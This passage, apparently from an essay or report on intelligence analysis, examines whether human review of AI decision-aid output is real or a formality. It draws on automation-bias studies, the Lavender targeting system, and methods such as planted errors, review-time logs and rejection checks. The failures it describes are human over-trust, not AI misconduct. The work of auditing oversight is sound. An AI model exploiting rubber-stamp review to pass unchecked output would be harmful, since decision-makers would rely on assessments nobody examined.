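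Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. For most judgements about a state, nobody will know for years, so an office has to rely on planted errors and on small questions whose answers become known sooner. It should report the results from each separately, because analysts may learn to recognise the planted errors. It also shouldn't set a target for overrides, because analysts will meet the target whatever the quality of the outputs.

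Omissions need to be measured separately. A random sample of low-ranked items can easily miss them. If one item in 500 is relevant, a sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing no relevant items. Planting relevant documents among the low-ranked items is a faster way to test whether the sampling works.

Some signs of over-trust can be detected without knowing whether the software's assessment was correct. The system can log how often reviewers opened the original source before signing, how long each review took, and how far analysts moved from their first estimate towards the software's. If the median review of a forty-page file takes four minutes, reviewers aren't reading the file. If analysts move towards the software's estimate just as far when its sources are poor as when they are good, they aren't weighing the evidence behind it.

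### When human review is only a formality

Some critics think human review of AI output is mostly a formality. Kahn and colleagues cite several scholars who warn that military decision aids can turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients. Analysts also have an incentive to defer to the software. One who approves a wrong alert shares the blame with the software, its developers and everyone else who approved it, while one who overrules a correct alert may be the only person who made a mistake. The organisation can cite an analyst's approval as proof of human control even if she had neither the time nor the standing to reject the alert.

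Skitka's experiment supports this view more than its defenders usually notice. The students had independent evidence from gauges on the same screen, which were never wrong, and they had the authority to ignore the aid. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, which suggests that giving busy people better evidence doesn't ensure they will use it.

The usual reply is that review works when reviewers have time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse. The Sandia experts and the West Point cadets show that people can resist wrong advice, at least on easy visual tasks that they are competent to judge. The soldiers in Munich had 30 minutes for an exercise that took experienced analysts an average of three hours and 49 minutes, and a reviewer with so little time could not have repeated the work. No experiment has tested all three conditions together on real intelligence assessments,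 so the reply is sensible but not established.

Authority is the hardest of the three to provide, because it depends on people above the reviewer. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is responsible for the resulting errors, not individual bias. They apply this to Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, more careful operators could have changed little.

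Making reviewers formally accountable with a signature line isn't enough either, because it doesn't make them feel accountable of their own accord. In Mosier and colleagues' study, telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

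An official can check fairly easily whether a reviewer is really examining the alerts. If 6% of alerts are wrong and the reviewer has approved 50 in a row, there is only about a 5% chance that all 50 were right. The official should ask to see the last alert the reviewer rejected and what happened to it afterwards. If the reviewer has never rejected one, the office should plant some errors before anyone relies on its approval. Until the reviewers catch them, the office should label the assessments it sends out as unreviewed software output.
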